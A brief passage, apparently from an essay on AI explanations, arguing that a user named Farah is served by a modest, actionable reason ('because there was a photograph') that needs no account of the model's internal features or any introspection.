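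Farah needs only a modest truth. "Because there was a photograph" identifies one thing that affected the decision and that she can do something about. It doesn't describe the features inside the model or how they interact, and the model could give that answer without any introspection.
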